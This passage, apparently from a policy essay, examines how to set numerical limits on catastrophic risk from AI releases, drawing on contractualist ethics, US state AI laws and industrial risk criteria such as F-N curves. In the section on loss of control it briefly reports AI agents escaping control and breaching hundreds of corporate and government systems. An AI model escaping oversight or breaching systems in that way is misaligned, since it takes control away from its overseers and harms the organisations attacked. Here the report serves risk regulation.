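- In Guns, each Californian has a separate 1 in 40 million chance of being shot. The chance that at least one dies is 63%, and the chance that at least two die is 26%.

If each Californian's complaint is discounted to 1 in 40 million, Johnson's leg outweighs it in all three cases. Otsuka would instead sacrifice the leg in both Dust and Wheel. Steuwer treats those two cases differently. In Dust, a particular person is already certain to die, and not knowing who it is doesn't weaken that person's complaint. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel has spun, so each Californian's complaint is small.

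The four-scenario release is most like Guns, because it probably won't kill anyone in a given year. In *Contractualism and Aggregation*, Sophia Reibetanz (1998) counts the eventual victim's complaint in full only when someone is certain to be harmed. Steuwer objects that the slightest chance of no one being harmed would then reverse the verdict. For instance, the Californians would lose their protection if the roulette wheel had a one-in-a-billion chance of jamming.

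To avoid this, an ex post contractualist can rank people by how badly they fare in each possible outcome. "The worst-off person" then means whoever ranks first in each outcome, and the contractualist discounts that person's complaint only by the chance that nobody is harmed. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of death and the second worst-off has a 26% chance.

### One AI release, judged three ways

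Applied to the four-scenario release, this ranking gives the following chances of death in a year, ignoring the small chance that two catastrophes coincide.

| Position in the ranking | Chance that the person in that position dies |
|---|---|
| 1st to 100th | 1 in 90 |
| 101st to 10,000th | about 1 in 900 |
| 10,001st to 1 millionth | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,001st to 8 billionth | 1 in 10 million |

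The person in position N dies only if at least N people die, so their chance of death is F, the value of the release's F-N curve at N. We can therefore read a limit on an F-N graph as a cap on the complaint at each position in the ranking, even though nobody knows who will occupy that position.

Whether the release is justified also depends on its benefits. HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for preventing one death makes the comparison easier, although contractualists don't usually put complaints in money. An ex ante contractualist values each person's yearly risk at about 11 pence. An ex post contractualist who uses the ranking values the worst-off person's risk at about £11,000. On an aggregative view, which adds up all gains and losses, 911 expected deaths count as a loss of £911 million. The release is justified on either contractualist view only if the largest gain to one person exceeds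 that view's figure, and on the aggregative view only if the total benefits exceed £911 million.

| Yearly benefit of the release | Ex ante | Ex post with ranking | Aggregative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20p each for 8 billion people (£1.6 billion) | Permit | Forbid | Permit |
| £1,500 each for 100,000 customers (£150 million) | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |
| One patient saved from certain death (£1 million) | Permit | Permit | Forbid |

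The ex ante view is so permissive that it would allow the release for the sake of customers whose combined gain is a sixth of the expected loss, because each customer has more at stake than each bystander. The ranking gives more protection in that case, but it would also allow 911 expected deaths to save one patient. When the benefits are spread evenly, the ex ante and aggregative views agree. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a related dilemma for contractualists. If they consider actual outcomes, most public policy becomes difficult to justify, and if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis. Fried goes further in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), arguing that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name and that the rest would forbid all action if they applied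 to ordinary risky conduct.

The pandemic counts for little under all three views. Eliminating it would lower the worst-off person's chance of death by less than 1%, because most of that chance comes from the city attack, and would lower the figures for the other two views by only 11%. At position 500,000 in the ranking, though, the chance of death would fall from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. A regulator who wants to restrict pandemics therefore has to consider the whole ranking, which a societal limit covers.

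The views also disagree about which safeguard to prioritize. Suppose a developer could either provide backup batteries that protect all the ventilator users, preventing 11 expected deaths a year, or halve the probability of the pandemic, preventing 50. The batteries would reduce each user's annual risk of death by 1 in 91,000, while the pandemic measure would reduce the risk for each person on Earth by 1 in 160 million. An ex ante contractualist would choose the batteries, and an aggregator would choose the pandemic measure. In public health, this conflict between helping those most at risk and saving the most people is known as Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) finds that ex ante contractualism matches intuition in many such cases but may be unable to match all of it. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen) develops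 a hybrid of the two approaches.

A regulator can adopt both kinds of limit without settling this dispute. An individual limit for vulnerable groups addresses the ex ante complaint of someone who faces unusually high risk. A societal limit ensures that the decision still accounts for a million deaths when each person's complaint is discounted separately.

### Do people care more about identified victims?

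Frick's approach gives identified people priority over unidentified ones. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends a similar priority on other grounds. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person nearby or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box. If the box were empty, firing the revolver instead would have endangered a real person for nobody's benefit.

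Some experiments suggest that the public shares this preference. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen which family to help than when it had yet to choose, although donors never learned who the family was. The difference resembles the one between Dust and Wheel. *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) found that people gave more than twice as much after reading about one named girl in Mali as after reading statistics about hunger.

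Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016), found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the 2007 study with about 1,000 participants and found no effect. The failure to replicate isn't decisive, because these participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original ones gave real money. Maier, Wong and Feldman also reanalysed the earlier meta-analysis and found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

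A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that the public will care less about a million deaths because nobody can name the victims. Even a strong effect wouldn't have settled whether those deaths should count for less, since people can have preferences they wouldn't defend on reflection.

### Consent to a risk that everyone bears

One reason to allow workers or volunteers to face higher risks than the public is that they can consent to those risks. Consent does much less to justify the risk from the AI release. If 800 million people use the model and all of them accept the risk in its terms of service, the other 7.2 billion people still haven't accepted it. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto any technology, and a vote in one country can't give consent for the rest of the world.

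A more practical test is whether each person would have reason to consent. Under this test, a regulator permits a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. A person who gains nothing from the model but bears a 1 in 8.8 million risk of death can expect to be slightly worse off, so the release would fail the test unless that person received some benefit in return.

But people disagree about how much benefit would be enough. One person might accept the risk for 11 pence a year and another only for £5. Scharding (2020) argues that people with such different attitudes could reasonably reject a common risk threshold, and proposes using the population's average preference about risk. That is a sensible way to set a public standard, but it doesn't secure everyone's consent, because people more cautious than average still bear a risk they would refuse.

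Compensation afterwards can't fill the gap either. At £1 million per death, a pandemic that killed a million people would require £1 trillion, which few developers could pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive it. Even for ordinary risks, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism fails to explain why eventual victims should be compensated. Consent may justify a looser individual limit for people who have really given it, but it gives no reason to leave anyone out of a societal limit, because customers' agreement doesn't make a pandemic any less likely to kill their neighbours.

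### People who are not yet born

Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why it is hard to say what complaint a future person could have about a policy. Who exists depends on when each child is conceived, and a major policy changes whether and when people meet and have children. After a century or two, most people alive might never have existed under a different policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

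In one of Parfit's examples, a community buries nuclear waste where it will be safe for a few centuries. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. Their lives were worth living, and none of them would have been born if the community had chosen a safer policy. It is therefore hard to say that the choice made them worse off.

If someone used a model's weights to start a pandemic 150 years after their release, the attack would leave its victims worse off. But many of the victims might never have existed without the changes that followed the release, so they couldn't complain that the release itself had made them worse off. People who were already alive at the release and were later harmed by the model could make that complaint.

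A contractualist can try to avoid the problem by considering positions instead of particular people. Scanlon's theory already does this with "standpoints", which resemble the regulators' hypothetical person. However, Zameska argues that a standpoint matters only if it represents someone real. If two risks are equal, this reasoning favours people known to exist over people who may never exist. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that, from both the ex ante and ex post perspectives, people who are sceptical about adding up claims have trouble accepting longtermism, the view that there are compelling moral reasons to improve the very far future.

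A limit on total loss can apply even when no one can be identified as worse off, because it compares possible futures by what happens to whoever is alive in them. If a million people die in a pandemic in one future, and a million different people live full lives in the other, the first is worse even though no individual is worse off in it. Parfit defended a principle of this kind for futures with the same number of people. He argued that it is worse if the people who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. Futures with different numbers of people are harder to compare, but a societal limit can avoid that problem by counting deaths and leaving out births that never happen. How to count the generations lost through extinction is a separate question.

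### Whom the criterion covers

A criterion should state whose deaths count, or a developer could leave people out without breaking it. For a societal limit, one sentence is enough:

> The limit counts the death of any person in any country, whether or not they used the model, agreed to the risk, could have been identified beforehand, or had been born when the developer released the model.

Whoever sets the limit would also need to decide whether to count an attacker's own death, since an attacker chooses the risk in a way that other victims don't. This decision will usually have little effect on the calculation.

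An individual limit needs more careful wording. If it refers only to the average person, it misses the ventilator users. But if it covers every describable group, it is impossible to meet. In Dust, for example, the group "Californians with the fatal gene" has one member, whose risk is 100%. The limit must therefore specify which groups the analyst has to assess. It could list groups with known vulnerabilities, such as people who depend on powered medical equipment, and require the developer to look for others before release. For differences within each group, it could follow the draft radiation rule and allow no more than about a 5% chance that a randomly chosen member exceeds the limit. It should also specify that failing to look for a vulnerable group does not justify using the average.

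## Defining the harm, the activity and the period

Suppose a draft law contains this sentence:

> The risk of a catastrophe from AI must not exceed 1 in 10,000.

Nobody could tell whether the four-scenario release complies with this figure, because the sentence doesn't specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe, which activity the limit covers or how long a period it applies to. It also leaves open whether to count all the risk or only what a new model adds, and whether 1 in 10,000 is an allowance for one model or for the whole industry. Most of these choices can change the result by a factor of 10 or more.

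### Where to draw the severity line

Three American states have set a severity threshold for catastrophic AI risk in law. California's law on large AI developers, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same threshold, although developers in Illinois don't have to publish a safety framework until 2028. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to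 reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors also used these figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack.

Other thresholds are higher. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

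The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without giving a figure. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The last column of the table shows how often the four-scenario release would cause an event above each line, counting deaths only.

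| Text | People | Money | Probability in the definition | Frequency for the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property damage | None | 1 in 90 a year |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | None | About 1 in 900 a year |
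| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | About 1 in 900 a year |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | None | Impossible to calculate |

If the draft law used the states' line and a period of one year, the release would exceed the limit by a factor of 111. With the line at 1,000 deaths, it would exceed the limit by a factor of 11, and with the line at a million deaths, by 0.1 per cent. If only extinction counted, the risk from the release would be one-thousandth of the limit.

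Even a small change to the threshold can matter. A California Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier version of SB 53, gives it as more than 100 people instead of more than 50. The city grid attack kills exactly 100, so it would no longer count, and the release's frequency would drop from 1 in 90 to about 1 in 900.

### Why a severity line is not a risk limit

None of these texts sets a limit on risk, because none gives a probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of helping someone kill 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. In both cases the harm exceeds the state laws' threshold. Those laws also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", and a court might decide that 1 in 100,000 isn't material, but a developer can't tell from the text. Article 3 of the EU's act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but its definition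 of systemic risk gives no number for either.

A severity line is only half of a risk threshold, which also needs a limit on how often harm that severe may occur. Casper describes the aim of AI risk management as "decreasing the rate at which very bad or catastrophic incidents can happen". A severity line alone may be enough for deciding which dangers a developer has to study and report, which is how the state laws use it, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to release a model.

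### Injuries, money and loss of control

A limit that counted only deaths would be the easiest to apply and would fit an F-N curve, but it would ignore an attack that blinded 10,000 people. The three state laws count serious injuries and deaths equally, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody exceeds their threshold. None of these laws includes "serious injury" in its list of definitions. A numerical limit would need a definition, because an estimate that counted every broken arm could be many times higher than one that counted only permanent disability.

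Drafters who include financial losses in the definition of harm must decide which losses to count and how to combine them with deaths. New York's act excludes any fall in the value of shares, so a stock-market panic does not qualify as a catastrophe by itself. The state laws join the thresholds for deaths and financial losses with "or", so an attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold, although most people would think it worse than one that kills 51 people and damages nothing.

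Adding the harms together would solve this, but it requires a price for a death. The ratio between the two thresholds in the state laws is $20 million per person. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean 2,000 people and $200 billion, its ratio is $100 million per person. Both are far above HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million. The drafters probably didn't intend these ratios as prices, which is a reason not to use them as such. A regulator can instead set separate limits for deaths and financial losses, each with its own frequency, and accept that some events causing both will fall below both limits.

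Loss of human control could count as a harm in its own right, or only as a route to other harms. The state laws take the second approach, under which a model that evades its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk only if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, could follow. Koessler and colleagues point out that a severity scale can also consist of events, such as a successful cyberattack or the acquisition of a biological weapon. A limit on models escaping control, modelled on the NRC's proposed cap on core melts, would be based on an event, and investigators could check it against actual incidents.

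But some escapes are much worse than others. The Harvard Gazette reports that rogue agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. If each breach counted as a loss of control, the industry would already have exceeded any limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the limit would be no help in judging the risk of a worse escape. A usable definition would need its own severity condition, such as covering only a model that keeps running on computers its developer can't shut down.

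Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, define intolerable risk much more broadly, to include severe harm to human rights, greater inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes to social norms. They worry that a narrow focus on weapons and other spectacular misuse lets developers ignore damage that builds up gradually, such as discrimination by systems that millions of people depend on. The concern is reasonable, but a limit on the frequency of disasters is a poor tool for addressing it. Discrimination doesn't occur as separate events that can be counted, and including it on a single scale would require a way to compare lost rights with deaths. Separate rules can cover those harms without making the limit on deaths impossible to calculate.

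### What counts as one event

The state laws, like a limit on societal risk, apply to "a single incident". If 30 attackers, acting separately, each used the same model to kill 10 people, 300 people would die but no single attack would count as a catastrophe. A collective limit on expected deaths would cover all these attacks, which is a reason to keep such a limit rather than broaden the definition of an incident.

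It is sometimes unclear which deaths belong to the same incident. Suppose a faulty update to a medical AI system kills five patients in each of 20 hospitals during the same week. Grouping the deaths by place gives 20 incidents of five deaths each, while grouping them by cause gives one incident with 100 deaths. Grouping by cause fits the purpose of a societal limit better, because the common fault produces the large toll. The grouping rule would also need a time window, especially for a pandemic that kills people over several years.

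### Which activity the limit covers

A limit on an industrial hazard usually applies to a unit of activity, such as a flight-hour or a year of running a plant. The choice of unit determines how the total risk allowed changes as the activity grows. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour allows a given type of fatal failure once every 20 years, and twice as much flying would allow it every 10. An AI limit could also apply to each conversation. With a billion conversations a day, a limit of one in a trillion per conversation would allow a catastrophe about every three years.

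A limit per model avoids this, but it encourages developers to divide one product into several. It also requires a rule for when an updated model becomes a new one. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" but leaves them to describe how they decide what is substantial. A limit per developer removes the incentive to divide products, though a company could then split itself up. The state laws guard against that in one provision, which counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates together. Only a limit on the whole industry restricts how often AI causes a catastrophe, which is what the public cares about. No single company can comply with such a limit, so someone has to divide it among companies.

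The text must also specify which stages of a model's life count. The state laws cover "development, storage, use, or deployment", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four terms. A limit on release alone would not cover the theft of stored weights or a model's escape during an internal test. Under the state laws, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a limit on deployment would not cover an accident during such an evaluation.

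The limit also needs a rule for modified copies of a model. According to Casper, stripping the safeguards from a model with published weights costs a few thousand dollars at most, and a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, turns up about 15,000 uncensored ones. A developer who publishes weights can therefore foresee that people will remove the safeguards. If the limit covers only the original version, the risk estimate will be based on safeguards that many copies lack.

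### When an attacker acts in between

In the four-scenario example, the pandemic starts only if someone asks an AI model for help, obtains materials, makes the pathogen and releases it. Because the model is only one cause of the deaths, the limit has to specify how much it must contribute for them to count.

A "but for" test counts only attacks that would not have succeeded without the model. A contribution test, like the one in the state laws, counts every attack to which the model materially contributed. Suppose that the annual probability of attackers causing a pandemic is 1 in 20,000 without the model and 1 in 10,000 with it, and that every successful attacker would get substantial help from the model if it were available. The "but for" test counts only the increase of 1 in 20,000, while the contribution test counts the full 1 in 10,000.

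Each test miscounts when several models are available. If an attacker gets material help from three models, each developer counts the same pandemic under a contribution test, and adding up their estimates gives three times the true frequency. If any one of the three models would have been enough, none of the developers counts the pandemic under a "but for" test. Overcounting is the safer error for a limit on catastrophes, and a regulator who sees all three estimates can correct it, but nobody would notice a pandemic that was missing from all three.

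The state laws narrow the causal link further. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they require the model to provide "expert-level assistance". They also exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and from harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. That argument may determine who pays damages or a penalty, but a risk estimate should ignore it, because blaming the attacker doesn't make the attack less likely.

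Attacks are also hard to foresee. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that a risk assessment has to cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer who lists fewer scenarios will arrive at a lower estimate of total risk. A regulator could reduce the advantage of listing fewer by publishing a minimum list that every developer has to assess.

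### Per year, per release or once for all

If an event has the same probability p every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 over 50 years, this gives 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The draft law's limit would be 50 times stricter if it applied to the whole 50 years instead of to each year, allowing a risk of only about 1 in 500,000 a year. Over the same 50 years, the city grid attack in the four-scenario example has about a 40% chance of happening and the national attack about a 5% chance.

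The formula gives the wrong total if the yearly risk changes. Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. The risk in the first year is 1 in 10,000, so the formula gives a total of about 0.5% over 50 years. The correct total is about 0.4%, which is the 1% chance of a flaw multiplied by the roughly 40% chance that a flawed model would cause a disaster in that time. It is lower because each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the model has no flaw. If attackers learn to use the model better or get cheaper equipment, the yearly risk rises and the formula gives too low a total.

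The total risk that a per-release limit allows depends on how often companies release models. If a company releases one a month and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever causing a catastrophe, the 600 releases over 50 years have nearly a 6% chance of causing at least one. A per-release limit also needs to specify the period over which risk is counted. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, so it can reassess the risk each year and stop if the estimate rises. It can't recall published weights, so the relevant figure for publishing them is the risk over the whole time that copies may remain in use.

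Such copies also accumulate. If developers publish the weights of five models a year, and each model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk for as long as copies survive, the combined risk reaches about 0.5% a year after 10 years. This increase would count against a yearly limit on the combined risk, but not against a yearly limit on each new model.

### Total risk and marginal risk

A limit can apply either to the total risk of a harm such as an engineered pandemic, including attacks carried out without AI, or to marginal risk, the amount that a model adds to some baseline.

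The case for limiting marginal risk rather than total risk is strong. A developer can't control the risk that existed before its model, and if that risk already exceeds the limit, a rule on total risk would forbid even a harmless model. Blocking a model that adds nothing to what search engines already offer would lose its benefits without saving anyone. The Frontier Model Forum treats heightened marginal risk as one of the features that justify special safeguards. It also warns that fixed standards could handicap development if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Raman and colleagues advise developers to compare a model with an "appropriate" base case before calling an increase in risk minimal or substantial.

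The difficulty is choosing the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a static standard, set at one point in time, with a comparison against current conditions, and warns that comparing against current conditions can lead to "risk creep". For example, suppose the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic starts at 1 in 1,000, and a rule allows each new model to raise the current level by up to 10%. If 20 releases each add the full 10%, the risk rises by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, to about 1 in 150 a year, even though every developer has obeyed the rule.

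Even with a frozen baseline, the risk can triple to 3 in 1,000 if each of the 20 models may add 10% of the original level. To hold the total at 1.1 in 1,000, the rule must apply the 10% limit to all the increases combined.

Risk can also rise without any developer appearing to add to it. Suppose Company A releases a model that raises the yearly risk from 1 to 3 in 10,000, and Company B then releases an equally capable one. B's model adds no risk compared with a world that already contains A's. If the regulator later asks A to withdraw its model, A can reply that withdrawal wouldn't help because B's is still available. Both comparisons are correct, but together they attribute the additional 2 in 10,000 to neither company.

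Some company policy already allows this kind of comparison. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated framework would let it consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The state laws are stricter on one point, because they exclude public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model, such as a chatbot). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. But the exclusion can apply once somebody posts the answer on an ordinary website.

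A marginal limit also needs clear units, because a percentage increase can be absolute or relative. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If the baseline risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, an increase of 0.01 percentage points adds 1 in 10,000, while a relative increase of 0.01% adds 1 in 10 million.

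A workable compromise is to measure how much risk all advanced AI adds compared with a world without it, cap that amount, and give each developer a share of the allowance. This keeps the fair part of the marginal approach, since developers aren't held responsible for natural pandemics or for attackers who never needed AI. It also stops a company from excusing its model's risks on the grounds that another company has already released a similar model. But the comparison becomes more speculative over time, because after 20 years of widespread AI use, nobody will know how capable attackers would have been without it.

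The rule should also specify whether reductions in risk can offset the risk a model adds. An AI system that speeds up vaccine design might save more people from pandemics than it endangers, and a marginal limit without offsets could block it. But if offsets are allowed, a developer might use a hoped-for benefit to cancel out a well-documented danger. Requiring the same standard of evidence for both would make this harder.

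### Dividing an industry-wide limit

Suppose the draft law limits the probability of a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole industry, and 50 models are in use. If the limit is divided equally, each model's share is 1 in 500,000 a year. The probability that at least one model causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the risks are connected. So if the estimates are right and every model stays within its share, the industry stays within its limit.

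If each model is instead allowed the whole 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk from an industry of 50 models could reach 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5% a year, which is the same as the risk from one model over 50 years. Over 50 years, those 50 models would have a 22% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Each developer could still have complied every year, so a regulator who checked them one at a time would find no breach.

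The difference is large for the four-scenario release. With the severity line at a million deaths, its frequency is almost exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, which would use up the entire industry's allowance and is 50 times an equal share.

Separate shares don't cover harm that requires using two models together. An attacker might use one model to plan an attack and another to write the software for it, and neither developer's estimate would include the combination. Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating such interactions and leaving a margin of safety. If the regulator reserved a fifth of the total for interactions, each of the 50 models would get 1 in 625,000.

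Equal shares are also wasteful, because most models pose almost no catastrophic risk while a few may need more than a fiftieth of the allowance. The regulator could instead give larger shares to models that are more capable or have larger benefits, provided the shares still add up to the limit. It would have to keep part of the allowance in reserve for new models, or reduce the existing shares whenever one arrived. It would also have to treat near-identical versions as one model, or a developer could double its share by releasing the same product under two names.

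American launch regulation offers a partial precedent for a combined limit. The FAA used to limit expected casualties from a launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic release and distant blast. In 2016 it replaced these limits with the present one of 100 in a million for all three together. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the permitted total barely changed, but operators gained flexibility. A launch with 60 in a million from debris and none from the other hazards would have broken the old rule but satisfies the new one. For AI, a combined limit would similarly let a developer offset a higher cyberattack risk with a lower pandemic risk, as long as both estimates were for events of the same severity.

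The precedent covers only the hazards of one launch. The limit applies separately to each launch, so 100 launches a year may together produce up to 0.01 expected casualties, and 1,000 may produce up to 0.1. A regulator who copied the launch rule for AI would combine the scenarios within each release, but would still have to set a yearly limit for all releases together.

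## Writing the limit as a curve, an expected number or a cap

After defining the harm, the activity and the period, a drafter still has to choose a formula for the limit. A cap limits how often events above one severity may happen. A ceiling limits the average number of deaths. An F-N line limits the frequency of events at every death toll. The choice has a large effect. When a cap and a ceiling are both derived from the same British figure, the four-scenario release exceeds the cap by a factor of 56 and the ceiling by a factor of 91,000.

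### The three formulas

As on an F-N curve, F(N) stands for the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. A cap specifies one death toll, N₀, and one frequency, p:

F(N₀) ≤ p

A ceiling sets a maximum, E, for expected deaths, with f as the yearly frequency of each possible event and n as its death toll:

f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … ≤ E

An F-N line gives a limit for every death toll at once:

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ for every N

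Here C is the frequency allowed for events with at least one death, and a determines how quickly the allowance shrinks as N grows. If a is 1, events that kill ten times as many people have to be ten times rarer, and if a is 2, a hundred times rarer. The formula gives a straight line on axes marked in powers of ten, and engineers call a its slope. The engineer Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on a line with slope 1. A drafter who thinks one large disaster is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents would choose a slope above 1.

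### The British point and the Dutch line

HSE's limit for major industrial sites is a cap, with N₀ = 50 and p = 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived it from the risk ministers had judged barely tolerable for people living near the installations at Canvey Island. It applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods.

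HSE's document contains no line, though it refers readers to techniques for extrapolating the figure to other death tolls. The simplest extrapolation assumes a slope of 1. For the line to pass through the British point, C has to be 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01:

F(N) ≤ 0.01 / N

This allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once every 1,000 years, and accidents with 1,000 or more once every 100,000 years.

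The British figure has less legal force than the word "intolerable" suggests. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and the risk consultants Burnup and Smith note that the document sets clear boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance on societal risk. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, says HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Under this policy, operators should make cheap improvements voluntarily and may leave expensive ones until they replace the plant.

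The Netherlands uses a line for nuclear plants. A decree in the official gazette, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 8 juli 2002 tot wijziging van het Besluit kerninstallaties, splijtstoffen* (2002), lets ministers refuse a licence if an accident has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of directly killing at least 10 people outside the plant. The clause covers accidents rarer than those that the safety systems have to control. For larger death tolls, Koessler and colleagues give the limit as 10⁻⁵/N² for 10 × N deaths. N here counts groups of ten deaths, so for n deaths in total the limit is:

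F(n) ≤ 10⁻⁵ / (n/10)² = 0.001 / n², for n of 10 or more

The allowed frequency is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. This is a power law, because multiplying the deaths by ten always divides the frequency by 100, although Koessler and colleagues call it an exponential decrease. In an exponential decrease, the frequency would fall by the same factor each time a fixed number of deaths was added. An exponential curve that matched the Dutch limit at 10 and 100 deaths would allow 1,000 deaths only once in 10²⁷ years, instead of once in a billion.

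To check whether a plant meets the limit, its operator needs an analysis that follows an accident through to deaths among the public. ANVS (2020), the Dutch nuclear regulator, publishes a guide to this "level 3" analysis, which is part of the risk assessment that the law requires.

The same decree uses a staircase of caps for the accidents that the safety systems do have to control. It limits the radiation dose, in millisieverts (mSv), to a person aged 16 or over:

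| Yearly frequency of the event | Highest dose allowed |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 0.1 mSv |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 mSv |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 mSv |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 100 mSv |

Ministers have to refuse a licence if a plant breaks these limits, whereas the line for deaths only gives them the option.

A regulator could turn a line into a staircase for AI by setting caps at a few points along it. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators who set limits on deaths usually specify several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of one. With the British line, the caps might be 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths, 1 in a million for 10,000 and 1 in 100 million for a million. Between these points, the staircase is looser than the line. An event that kills 9,999 people counts only against the 100-death cap, so it may happen 100 times as often as the line would allow.

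### What a single cap leaves out

The two invented chemical works both meet HSE's cap, but both would fail the British line.

The works with three possible accidents exceeds the line at 20 deaths. The line allows accidents that kill 20 or more people once every 2,000 years, but a pipe rupture or tank failure happens about once every 900. The cap doesn't cover the pipe rupture, which kills fewer than 50 people. The works whose one accident would kill everybody exceeds the line at 4,000 deaths, where the line allows a 1 in 400,000 chance a year and the actual chance is four times that.

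A cap also stops applying abruptly below its threshold, so a company can exempt a scenario by arguing that the attack would kill 45 people instead of 55. On a line with slope 1, the same revision changes the allowed frequency by only about a fifth.

A cap has the advantage of requiring little information. To test a pandemic scenario against a cap at 10,000 deaths, analysts need the scenario's probability and some confidence that it would kill at least that many people. They don't have to decide whether it would kill one million or 100 million, which nobody could settle in advance for an engineered pathogen. Under the British line, that difference would change the allowed frequency by a factor of 100. Where death tolls are this uncertain, one or two caps may use the available evidence better than a line that requires a complete curve.

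### Expected deaths as the sum of F(N)

Because the area under an F-N curve equals expected deaths, a drafter can compare a line with a ceiling. To see why the two are equal, consider an accident that kills k people and has a yearly frequency of f. It counts towards F(1), because it kills at least one person, and towards F(2), F(3) and so on up to F(k), but not towards F(k + 1). Adding up F(N) over every N therefore counts its frequency k times and gives f × k, which is the accident's contribution to expected deaths. The same is true of every other accident, so:

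expected deaths = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

At the works with three accidents, F is 0.0111 at N = 1, 0.0011 from N = 2 to 20, and 0.0001 from N = 21 to 100. The sum of F over N from 1 to 100 is 0.0111 + 19 × 0.0011 + 80 × 0.0001 = 0.04, the same figure as in the table of accidents.

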